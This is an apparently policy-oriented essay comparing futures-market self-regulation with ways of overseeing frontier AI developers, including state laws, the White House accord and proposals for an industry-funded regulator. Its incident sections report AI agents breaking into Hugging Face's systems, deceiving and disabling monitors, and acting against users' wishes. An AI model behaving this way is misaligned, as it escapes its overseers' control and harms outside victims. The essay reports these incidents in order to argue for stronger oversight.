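The exchanges can fairly say that prior approval protected the public less than it seems to have. From 1974 to 2000 the CFTC asked whether each contract served an economic purpose, such as helping a business to hedge. By its own account, it never prohibited a futures contract for failing that test. It approved contracts on consumer prices, catastrophe insurance, barge freight and the temperature in Atlanta. An exchange official from Minneapolis told Congress in 1982 that the process was "very costly and time consuming".

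Nobody can easily predict which contracts will prove useful, either. In 1976 an advisory committee to the CFTC pointed out that a successful contract can bring large benefits, whereas "lack of success generally means simply that the contract is not traded". It therefore makes sense to let exchanges try many ideas and see which attract traders, which supports Selig's case for principles-based regulation.

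Some event contracts seem useful. A Federal Reserve paper cited in the CFTC proposal found that Kalshi's prices may represent the range of plausible economic outcomes better than surveys or traditional financial forecasts. A company worried about a new tariff could hedge against it directly instead of guessing which share prices it would affect. PTG (2026), a group of trading firms, urged the CFTC to focus on designing contracts that resist manipulation and settling them from objective, verifiable data, rather than on broad prohibitions. That approach would have ruled out the bet on Armstrong's words but not contracts on inflation.

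The committee's argument assumes that bad contracts are unpopular, but a contract that tempts athletes to cheat or officials to leak military plans may attract plenty of trading, partly because some traders know the outcome in advance.

The case for speed also depends on how much harm a delay would do. In March 2010 an exchange called Media Derivatives voluntarily asked the CFTC to approve contracts on a film's opening-weekend takings. Film studios objected. The CFTC took about three months and approved the contracts in June, relying on safeguards that included a ban on trading by employees who compiled the box-office figures. The next month Congress banned such contracts. Since nobody had traded them, there were no positions to unwind. Three months might be too long to wait for a contract on a coming election, but the wait would have done little harm for a new category such as sport, where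 an exchange expects to sell contracts for years.

### Could a developer certify its own model?

A frontier developer could file a certificate, much like an exchange's, stating that a new model met the developer's legal duties. The developer would attach the test results and could release the model the next day. This process would suit an industry where a company can lose its lead if it is delayed by a few weeks, and the overseer would not need to understand every model in advance. The safety of this process would depend mainly on what the overseer could do if it found a problem a week later.

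| A week after launch | Event contract | Model on the developer's servers | Model with published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an order stop further use? | Yes | Yes, for customers who depend on those servers | No |
| Can it reverse what has happened? | Mostly, by closing positions | Only partly | No |
| How much can the public lose? | Mainly the money staked | Depends on what users did with the model | Depends on what anyone does with it, indefinitely |

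The CFTC accepts that it may ban contracts after trading has begun, and says that exchanges would then close out traders' positions. If 10,000 people had each put 60 cents into a banned contract, returning their money would cost $6,000. The direct loss can't exceed the money staked, which the exchange holds. But closing positions would not undo a rigged match or a leaked military plan.

Withdrawing a hosted model stops new requests, but the developer cannot recover what the model has already produced. Someone may have used it in the first week to write malicious software or to generate training data for another model. If the developer has published the weights, an order to withdraw the model could not even stop further use.

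Self-certification would therefore suit only releases that a developer can reverse before they do much harm. A small update to a hosted model could go ahead on the developer's word. A developer could release a more capable model to a few thousand vetted customers first, then file a new certificate each time it wanted to expand access. It would need approval before publishing the weights of a model that came close to a dangerous capability. That approval could be quick if government testers had already examined the model.

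The certificate would also have to contain statements that somebody could prove false. "This model is safe" is as hard to disprove as "this contract is not readily susceptible to manipulation". A better certificate would identify the exact version of the model, list every test the developer ran on it, with the results, and specify how quickly the developer could shut it down. The overseer could then penalise a false certificate without proving that the model was dangerous.

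An AI overseer would need the power to suspend any release while it investigates, even if the developer objects. The CFTC can suspend a listing while it pursues a false certification or considers a change to the terms, but in a public-interest review it can only ask the exchange to suspend it. Nadex could legally ignore such a request. A developer earning hundreds of millions of dollars a month from a new model would have a much stronger reason to do so than Nadex did.

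Congress would have to decide what happens if the overseer misses its deadline. Letting the release continue is acceptable for a hosted model, which the overseer can still withdraw later. A missed deadline would have to block the release of published weights, because the overseer couldn't withdraw them afterward. An understaffed or hostile agency could then block every open model by doing nothing. To prevent this, Congress could give developers the right to obtain a court order after, say, 60 days that forces the agency to decide but leaves the safety question to the agency.

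Prior review is more practical for AI than for event contracts because there are fewer models to review. If a dozen developers each released six significant models a year, the overseer would have 72 to examine, compared with 1,600 event contracts in 2025. Four reviewers working for three weeks on each model would require about 19 full-time people. Hiring 19 people who can evaluate a frontier model would be difficult and expensive, but the cost is small compared with the developers' revenue. The number of models could grow quickly if developers released many specialised versions, so the overseer would need a rule for which changes count as a new model. Developers would then have an incentive to describe a major change as an update.

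## What binds frontier developers now: their own frameworks and the White House accord

California has required something close to self-certification from frontier developers since January 2026. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of how it assessed the model's catastrophic risks and what it found, but no official has to read the summary before the release. New York, Illinois and the European Union have similar rules, and in September 2026 six companies made further promises to the White House. Under all these arrangements, developers write most of their own safety rules and do much of the checking themselves.

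### A policy the developer writes and must obey

California's law, known as SB 53, covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties fall on those whose revenue, counted together with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Each of these large developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The text of the Act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, lists ten subjects for the framework to cover. They include how the developer:

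- decides whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe;
- reduces those risks, and reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- uses outside evaluators;
- protects unreleased models from theft;
- manages the risk that a model in internal use gets round the company's controls.

The Act defines catastrophe narrowly. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

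These duties resemble core principles because they leave the method to the company, but they are less demanding. NYMEX had to prevent price distortion regardless of its own rulebook, whereas SB 53 mostly requires a developer to describe its approach. A developer would break the law if its framework left out one of the ten subjects, but apparently not if it covered all ten with weak promises. The Act gives no agency the power to reject a framework for being weak.

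The duty to comply is the strongest part of the Act, because it lets the state's Attorney General sue a developer for breaking its own policy. But the developer can change the policy, and has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons. It could apparently drop a demanding test on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and explain the change on 31 March. Its release report would still have to summarise the assessments it had done, so a careful reader might notice that the test was missing. Developers also have a reason to promise little from the start. Futures exchanges had a similar reason when their lawyers advised them to cut back their fair-trading rules.

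California receives some information the public does not. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The office keeps these reports confidential and will publish anonymized annual summaries from 2027.

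The Act also protects staff who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Such protections could have helped someone like MF Global's finance chief, whose objections to the use of customers' money stayed inside the firm.

Supporters see this as a sensible way to regulate something that few officials understand. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design safety practices while public bodies verify what the companies say. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Selig makes a similar case for core principles in futures markets. But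 the public bodies' part, verification, is less developed. *Trust but Verify* recommends that California build up its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government hears enough about serious incidents.

### New York, Illinois and Europe

Legislators elsewhere have settled on the same basic duties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that nine laws, bills and voluntary codes all call for developers to write and publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce risks. They differ more on deadlines, outside checks and penalties.

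| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ calculations | Nearly the same | Above 10²⁵, plus smaller ones the European Commission designates |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Outside evaluation | Optional, but the developer must disclose how far it used any | Optional, with similar disclosure | Expected by the code, with exceptions |
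| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more |

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an office for frontier developers inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office could bring New York closer than California to having a supervising agency, if it hires people who can judge a safety framework.

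Illinois followed in mid-2026 (KPMG, 2026). Its law largely copies the other two but requires large developers to undergo an independent audit (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*). This is the biggest difference among the three states' laws, because an auditor can compare what a company did with what it promised in its framework. Without an audit, California's Attorney General would have to learn of a breach from an employee, a reporter or the company.

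The European code of practice works much like the CFTC's acceptable practices. The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties, and the code describes one way of meeting them. A company may refuse to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, and show by other means that it complies with the Act. The European rules also cover a wider range of harms than the American ones. CSIS lists large-scale manipulation, violations of rights and disruption of infrastructure among them.

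### What a $1 million fine can deter

Even for a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is less than 18 hours' revenue. But most of that revenue would come in anyway, so the fairer comparison is with the extra money from releasing a model early. Suppose a new model raises a developer's revenue by 10 per cent, and the developer breaks one of its duties to release it sooner. The maximum fine would outweigh only a short head start:

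| Developer's annual revenue | Extra revenue per day | Head start worth $1 million | Head start the fine deters if the chance of paying it is one in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $137,000 | About 7 days | Under 2 days |
| $12 billion | $3.3 million | About 7 hours | Under 2 hours |

The last column applies the deterrence condition used earlier for brokers. Its figures somewhat overstate the incentive to release early, because revenue is not profit and one early release might involve several violations. Even so, ten maximum fines would offset the larger company's gain from only about three days' head start. A European fine of 3 per cent of its revenue, or $360 million, would offset the gain from about 110 days.

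As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have collected any penalty under SB 53. The European Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August. For now, a developer probably worries more about lawsuits and losing customers than about fines from either.

### Federal testing by consent

The federal government has asked developers to let it test models before release but does not require them to. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that allows agencies up to 30 days to examine the most advanced models for national security risks. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Trump had refused to sign an earlier version on 21 May because it might slow American companies down. The White House said that it was not overseeing all new models and that doing so would be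 government overreach.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing body, already had agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to CSIS, the center has since added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These voluntary agreements give officials access sooner than legislation would, and they give government testers practice that a future regulator would need. But testers are in a weak position to deliver bad news, since the developer can refuse the next test.

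Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute worried instead about the discretion the order gives the director of the National Security Agency, who largely decides which models qualify for testing. He thought the government could use it against companies it was in dispute with, such as Anthropic. Ten days later, the government used its export-control powers to bar people who are not US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The scale on which Mythos could find software vulnerabilities may well have justified this. But when officials have so much discretion, a developer can't easily tell whether a restriction is a security measure or a reprisal.

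### The accord of 29 September

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence takes its name from the administration's new term for AI. Its company signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Nvidia makes most of its money from chips, while Microsoft and Amazon, which both develop large models, are not on the list. The two-page document says that companies training and releasing frontier models should have four layers of control:

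1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. These should also stop models from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that hears from all of these people and sees that problems get fixed.

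This is a reasonable design, and it resembles how banks and brokers organise their own supervision, but it lacks anyone outside the company who can act if the layers fail. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the accord as a start. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, answered that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

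The Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversees the accord. Congress has given it no authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), but in October its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents or inadequate fixes. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). One of its leaders is building a system for companies to report hacks and other failures to the government. The task force has until about 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI, and Clayton may let the industry set up an SRO (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

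The accord originally contained no dates. In early December the six companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set out:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own staff team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
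| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic in-house standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is keeping its promises |

Dates make the promises easier to check, and by New Year's Day reporters will be able to ask each company who its auditor is. But the auditor is due a month before the standards, and its findings have no deadline. Each company also chooses its own auditor and writes the standards. Peregrine's outside accountant at least had to apply auditing rules that Wasendorf did not write, and he still fooled her for years.

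State law could make some of these promises enforceable. If a developer put the accord's four layers into its SB 53 framework, California could sue it for abandoning them. If it falsely told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls, it might also break consumer-protection law. A cautious company lawyer would therefore advise keeping the accord out of the framework and saying little about the auditor.

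### Who noticed the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI already had SB 53 duties by then, though the accord was still two months away. The sequence of events comes mainly from OpenAI's own report, as Forlini (2026) describes it in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*:

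| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–13 July | The main part of the attack takes place |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether the attack has affected its own data |
| 19 July | One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

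This was a clear failure of surveillance. The victim found the attack first and had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised who was behind it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI accepted that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. As with NYMEX and Amaranth, the evidence was in the overseer's own records, but here the overseer was also the company with the most to lose from finding it.

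SB 53's reporting rule would have done little to speed up disclosure. Developers have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so a report would not have been due until 4 August, three weeks after the attack ended. OpenAI went public well before then. But counting from discovery gives developers with worse monitoring more time to report, because they discover incidents later.

The break-in may not even have been a critical safety incident under the Act. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, since Hugging Face said that the intrusion reached five customer datasets. The category most likely to apply is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California alleges that OpenAI's models tried to deceive the company's monitors. However, the Act makes an exception for tests designed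 to bring out such deception. This test was designed to measure hacking ability, so the exception probably does not apply, but a company that wanted to avoid reporting could argue that it does.

OpenAI did let outsiders investigate, and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and time with its staff. The investigators were two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was published on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack, whereas the CFTC has taken around 20 months to publish some of its rule enforcement reviews. Redwood Research called the exercise an excellent precedent.

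The investigation set a precedent for inquiries on the company's terms. OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, although the activity that led up to the attack had begun in May. That left out the period in which somebody might have noticed the problem and stopped it. Before the investigation, METR had proposed a much broader inquiry, in which outside researchers could run the models, interview staff and search the training data. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months, so a short first report followed by a full one would make sense, but only a government body or a contract could guarantee the full one.

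Other developers have had similar trouble. Mascellino reported that Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its Claude models getting into outside systems without permission, and that Meta had disclosed an incident during testing. In May 2026, METR had published a review of 44 incidents in which agents from major developers knowingly acted against their users' wishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their best internal models and unpublished information with METR for the review. The companies were not hiding the general problem, and they were willing to let the same outsider examine them even though they compete with each other. That willingness would help a self-regulatory body, but METR's review did not prevent the attack in July.

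OpenAI says it now isolates its test environments more strictly and further restricts their internet access. It also monitors its agents' written reasoning, tool use and actions more closely. These are sensible fixes for the faults it found but, as with the NFA's changes after Peregrine, there is little evidence yet that they work.

### Who could punish OpenAI

The first demand for a remedy came from the victim, Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He could ask because the harm had a single, well-known victim with a public platform. An incident that created a risk for everyone but did no visible damage would leave nobody in a position to make such a demand.

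Public authorities acted later, using general consumer law. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that it had joined 14 other states in demanding answers. CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer-protection law, had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents. At the signing of the accord, Trump did not mention the commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors in AI.

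California went furthest. Its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI on the 30th and sued on 16 November. The complaint alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Its most important claim is that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had told the public about only 27. Some of the others may have been trivial or due to appear in a later report. If the numbers are right, though, OpenAI disclosed about three times as many incidents under subpoena as it had voluntarily.

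The size of the penalty depends on how a court counts violations. The unfair competition law allows $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and Bonta has sued two OpenAI entities. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by both, the total would be $400,000. If the court instead counted each customer who relied on a misleading safety claim, a million customers would bring the total to $5 billion. Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it operates. An order to change its operations would probably matter most, because it could bind OpenAI to safety duties that the legislature has not imposed on other developers.

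*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports a company spokesman's complaint that the suit singles OpenAI out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. He pointed to the reports and new safeguards that followed the incident. The complaint has some force, because Bonta's case draws on OpenAI's own publications, including an admission in October that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. If publishing safety problems mainly exposes developers to lawsuits, others may publish less. A supervising agency could avoid this by requiring every developer to report the same kinds of incident and punishing only those that hid them or failed to act.

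A private class action over the break-in also invokes SB 53, according to Duball, although only the Attorney General can collect the Act's penalties. Neither Xinhua nor Boone mentions an SB 53 claim in California's suit. If the state has left it out, the most likely reasons are the low maximum fine and uncertainty about what counts as a critical safety incident, and either would be a bad sign for a law written specifically for this industry.

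Self-policing has led to fixes but no penalties, and the cases that might lead to a penalty are still in the courts. The other companies in the accord cannot fine OpenAI or suspend its membership. The NFA, by contrast, barred Chazon for withholding a set of bank statements, without any evidence of fraud. A signatory to the accord that withheld two-thirds of its incidents from the public would face no comparable penalty from its peers.

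### Who shaped the rules

The developers' influence is clearest in what happened to proposals for mandatory outside evaluation. New York's bill required it until legislators took it out after what CSIS calls fierce opposition. California legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and none of the newer state bills that CSIS compared includes such a requirement. CSIS found that, in general, the more modest proposals that matched what companies already did became law and the stricter ones failed.

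This might be capture, or it might be prudent because few organisations can competently audit a frontier developer and a bad audit could falsely reassure people. But Illinois passed the audit requirement a few months later, and six companies have now promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of December. So it is hard to argue that audits were impractical, and the companies may simply prefer an auditor they can dismiss.

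The industry was also divided over SB 53. An analysis for the California State Assembly listed Anthropic as a supporter. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business groups said they would oppose it unless it was amended. OpenAI later endorsed the three state laws as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState. A developer that already publishes a safety framework gives up little by supporting a law that requires its rivals to do the same. That is a selfish reason to back a useful rule, and the NFA's larger members had similar reasons to want compulsory membership.

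Money is a more obvious concern at the federal level. Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The gift does not prove that OpenAI bought a lenient accord, since Trump had repealed many of his predecessor's AI rules within hours of taking office in January 2025 and has opposed new ones ever since. But it makes the accord a poor way to reassure the public. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 73 per cent of respondents said they worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

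Oversight also depends, less visibly, on experts whom the developers also hire. Of the people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie report about SB 53, one has since joined Anthropic and another OpenAI. A third now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' incident reports. None of these moves is improper, and the state needs such people. But the companies can pay far more than a state emergency office, and any new overseer would have to recruit from the same small group.

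## The 2026 proposals for an industry-funded AI regulator

In 2026, the idea of an industry-funded AI regulator went from a law student's article to a White House review in under three months. The regulator would be based on FINRA, the self-regulator for securities brokers, which the SEC supervises. One attraction was that it could pay market salaries, and so compete with developers for the few people able to judge their models.

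### How the idea spread

In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (April 2026) argued that Congress should require every frontier developer to join one self-regulatory body, because competition discourages developers from adopting strict safety rules on their own. Anthropic had recently dropped a guarantee about its new models, saying it made little sense to keep one "if competitors are blazing ahead". Thomas wanted to build the body from the Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary industry group that already included every major developer except xAI.

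In June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal regulation, and Google's borrowed FINRA's structure (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for an industry-funded standards body, which he hoped would be working by the end of the year.

Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. The regulator would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's version of the story, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). AI companies would help set its standards, as would Wall Street firms, which worry about AI-assisted hacking. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it.

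Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk all praised Hassabis's proposal. That summer's events probably contributed to their support. In June, the government's export controls had led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and officials had asked OpenAI to release a new model to a small group of partners first. OpenAI was cleared for a full launch in July, which the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, thought had made government approval an established practice. But no statute specified how a company could get that approval. Developers could reasonably prefer a regulator with written rules, even strict ones, and might prefer it more if they helped write the rules.

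The White House does not appear to have adopted or rejected Bessent's plan since July, or to have published its text. In September the administration chose the voluntary accord instead, although the task force overseeing it may still let the industry set up an SRO. Hassabis's target of a working body by the end of 2026 now looks unachievable. It was always ambitious, since the CFTC registered the NFA seven years after Congress first allowed it to register such a body, and the NFA began work a year later.

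### What each proposal would create

Thomas's July article is the most detailed of the proposals. The Bessent plan is known only from press reports, which do not specify most of its design.

| | Thomas, July | Google and Hassabis | Bessent plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for developers with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ calculations | Voluntary at first, then a condition of deploying models in the United States | Not reported |
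| Board | Independent majority; developers elect the industry's governors | Independent technical experts | Not reported |
| Funding | Levy on companies that supply computing power | Industry | Unclear |
| Supervising agency | A new one in the Commerce Department | Federal government | SEC |
| Testing | Before external or internal use, with audits from training onwards | Up to 30 days before release, for cyber, biological and deceptive abilities | Unclear |
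| Enforcement | SRO imposes lighter penalties; agency handles suspensions and large fines | Little detail | Not reported |
| Foreign models | Same rules, but no vote for foreign firms | Covered by the rules; Google eventually wants countries to accept each other's tests | Not reported |

Thomas rejected the SEC as supervisor because it lacks the technical knowledge and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. He would build the new agency around the model testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The SEC has far more experience supervising SROs, but it could share that experience with another agency more easily than it could hire AI testers.

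The agency would also control the membership threshold, so that existing members could not set it to suit themselves. NYMEX's leniency with Amaranth supports this choice.

Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three, but each new independent governor would need majority support from both groups. Thomas wants the industry to respect the people who judge it, but his rule would also let the industry keep out critics. On a board with eight independent governors and six from industry, three industry governors could block any candidate by withholding their votes. If they kept two independent seats empty, the independent governors would lose their majority. Congress could prevent this by letting the agency fill any seat that stayed empty for 90 days.

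The funding method, a levy on computing providers, is more original. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year. If American spending on AI computing is $300 billion a year, a 0.1 per cent levy would raise $300 million, enough to pay 150 such engineers and leave half the money for computing and other expenses. Because providers would pass the levy on to all their customers, the SRO could suspend a developer without losing a large share of its income. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon are large providers as well as developers, so the money would still come from a small group. The levy would also have to cover computing that a company supplies to itself.

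Thomas would allow cloud companies and resellers to offer a foreign model only after the SRO had certified it. If the model's weights were public, an American company could deploy it only if it was on a government register of tested models, and the company would have to attest that it had not weakened the model's safeguards. He accepts that determined individuals would get round these rules, but expects the rules to cover most business use.

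Most of this needs a statute. Until one passes, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act, which lets competing companies cooperate on national security, to shield a voluntary SRO from antitrust claims. Federal buyers could then require compliance with its standards. The SRO would gain some experience before it had legal powers, though a developer could still leave.

### Why FINRA, and not the NFA

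Thomas mentions futures trading only in a list of fields where Congress has used SROs. FINRA was probably the more obvious example because it is much better known. Its $1.3 billion budget is almost as large as the SEC's. OpenAI and Anthropic were also considering selling shares to the public, which would bring them under the SEC anyway.

| | FINRA | NFA |
|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 3,000 brokerage firms | 2,831 futures firms |
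| Supervising agency | SEC | CFTC |
| Governing board | 12 public, 10 industry | 8 public, 14 industry |
| Disciplinary cases | 431 in 2025 | No total in its annual review |

On two of these points, FINRA is the better model for AI. Its public governors can outvote the industry, and it publishes enough about its disciplinary work for outsiders to see that it is declining. The two bodies are otherwise similar, since both register firms, examine them and can expel them.

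The bigger difference is that securities law gives FINRA broad aims, such as preventing fraud, whereas the law governing futures exchanges sets out a list of core principles. The AI proposals focus more on who should write the rules than on what Congress should require those rules to achieve. Without such a list, an AI regulator could write lenient rules, enforce all of them, and claim that it had done its job.

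FINRA's history includes a failure much like the Chicago exchanges' in 1989. Its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded there. Dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks and found that for 70 of them, dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as $10⅛. Avoiding odd eighths kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares at $10.25 instead of $10.125 paid an extra $125.

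After newspapers reported the findings, dealers in several leading stocks began using odd eighths almost at once. The Justice Department settled an antitrust case with 24 firms in 1996. The SEC censured the NASD that year for failing to investigate signs of the practice and for letting dealers influence its discipline. The NASD agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years and separated its regulatory arm from the market. According to Thomas, the scandal also led the SEC to require public seats on the governing board. The board that the AI proposals favor is partly a response to a problem that two academics had to find in price data the NASD already had.

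### Private bodies tend to become more governmental

Congress had already been moving power from these self-regulators to the SEC, as a Cato Institute essay on copying FINRA explains. The 1934 securities law left exchanges primarily responsible for regulation. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted the government to hold its power in reserve, like a shotgun "behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned, ready for use". Congress soon extended this approach to dealers outside the exchanges, which led to the creation of the NASD. In 1975, after self-regulators had fallen short, Congress gave the SEC more power to review their discipline and to approve and change their rules. The NASD merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm in 2007 to form FINRA.

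The essay predicts that the same would happen to an AI regulator. A private body that could keep a product worth billions of dollars off the market would need close federal supervision, partly for constitutional reasons. Each new approval or appeal would then reduce the speed that made self-regulation attractive.

This prediction is fair, but the result need not be bad. Cato concedes that some of the SEC's added power was justified, and FINRA still does most of the routine examination of brokers. Some decisions also need to be made faster than others, so an SRO could update a test for hacking ability in a week and leave the agency to decide more slowly whether to ban a model. FINRA's minor rule changes already take effect immediately, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them.

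Cato would instead divide the work among several private bodies. A body for cyber risks might answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. CAISI would set minimum standards for all of them. Each supervising agency would already understand its subject, and evaluators could compete to develop better tests. The government would keep the power to impose penalties and bans.

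The last part of this is sensible, but the Hugging Face break-in suggests a problem with dividing the subject among several bodies. The break-in was a cyberattack, so the cybersecurity body would presumably have investigated the damage. But it happened because OpenAI had lost control of agents in a test, and the same weakness could have let out a model with dangerous biological knowledge. Several bodies might each have held part of the evidence, as NYMEX and ICE did with Amaranth. The bodies would also have to share a very small supply of qualified staff.

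### Who pays the tester, and what it can know

Another worry is that companies would pay for their own evaluation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published in July, compared this with credit ratings before 2008, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. It recommended that no money from AI companies should influence the definition of a safe or properly tested model, though the companies could instead pay for shared testing equipment.

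The comparison is weaker for a single compulsory regulator, because a developer could not switch to a more lenient SRO the way a bond issuer could switch to a more generous rating agency. The few developers funding the SRO could still press for a smaller budget or friendlier board members. Paying for the standards from public funds would be cheap, since writing a test costs far less than the computing needed to run it on every new model, but Congress could then cut that funding.

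The Council's other concerns are harder to answer. A body with early access to every developer's models would be a prime target for spies, and some of its findings would be national secrets. Government laboratories might therefore have to run the most sensitive tests, leaving the SRO to check how developers train, store and monitor their models. Allies might also distrust an American industry body. Finally, the science of testing frontier models is unsettled, and models can change after they pass. Hiring good staff would not solve this, but an SRO could start with duties where a breach is easier to recognise, such as keeping a model contained during testing.

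The 2008 financial crisis raises a broader doubt about modelling AI oversight on financial regulation at all. FINRA oversaw the brokerage subsidiaries of the big investment banks, but the SEC supervised the five largest groups as a whole, under a programme they could leave at any time. By late September 2008 none of the five remained an independent investment bank. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, closed the programme that month, concluding that "voluntary regulation does not work". The episode is mainly evidence against voluntary supervision, including the voluntary first stage that Google proposed. It also suggests that an AI regulator should examine the whole corporate group, because a body that examined only the subsidiary selling a model could miss how the parent used it internally.

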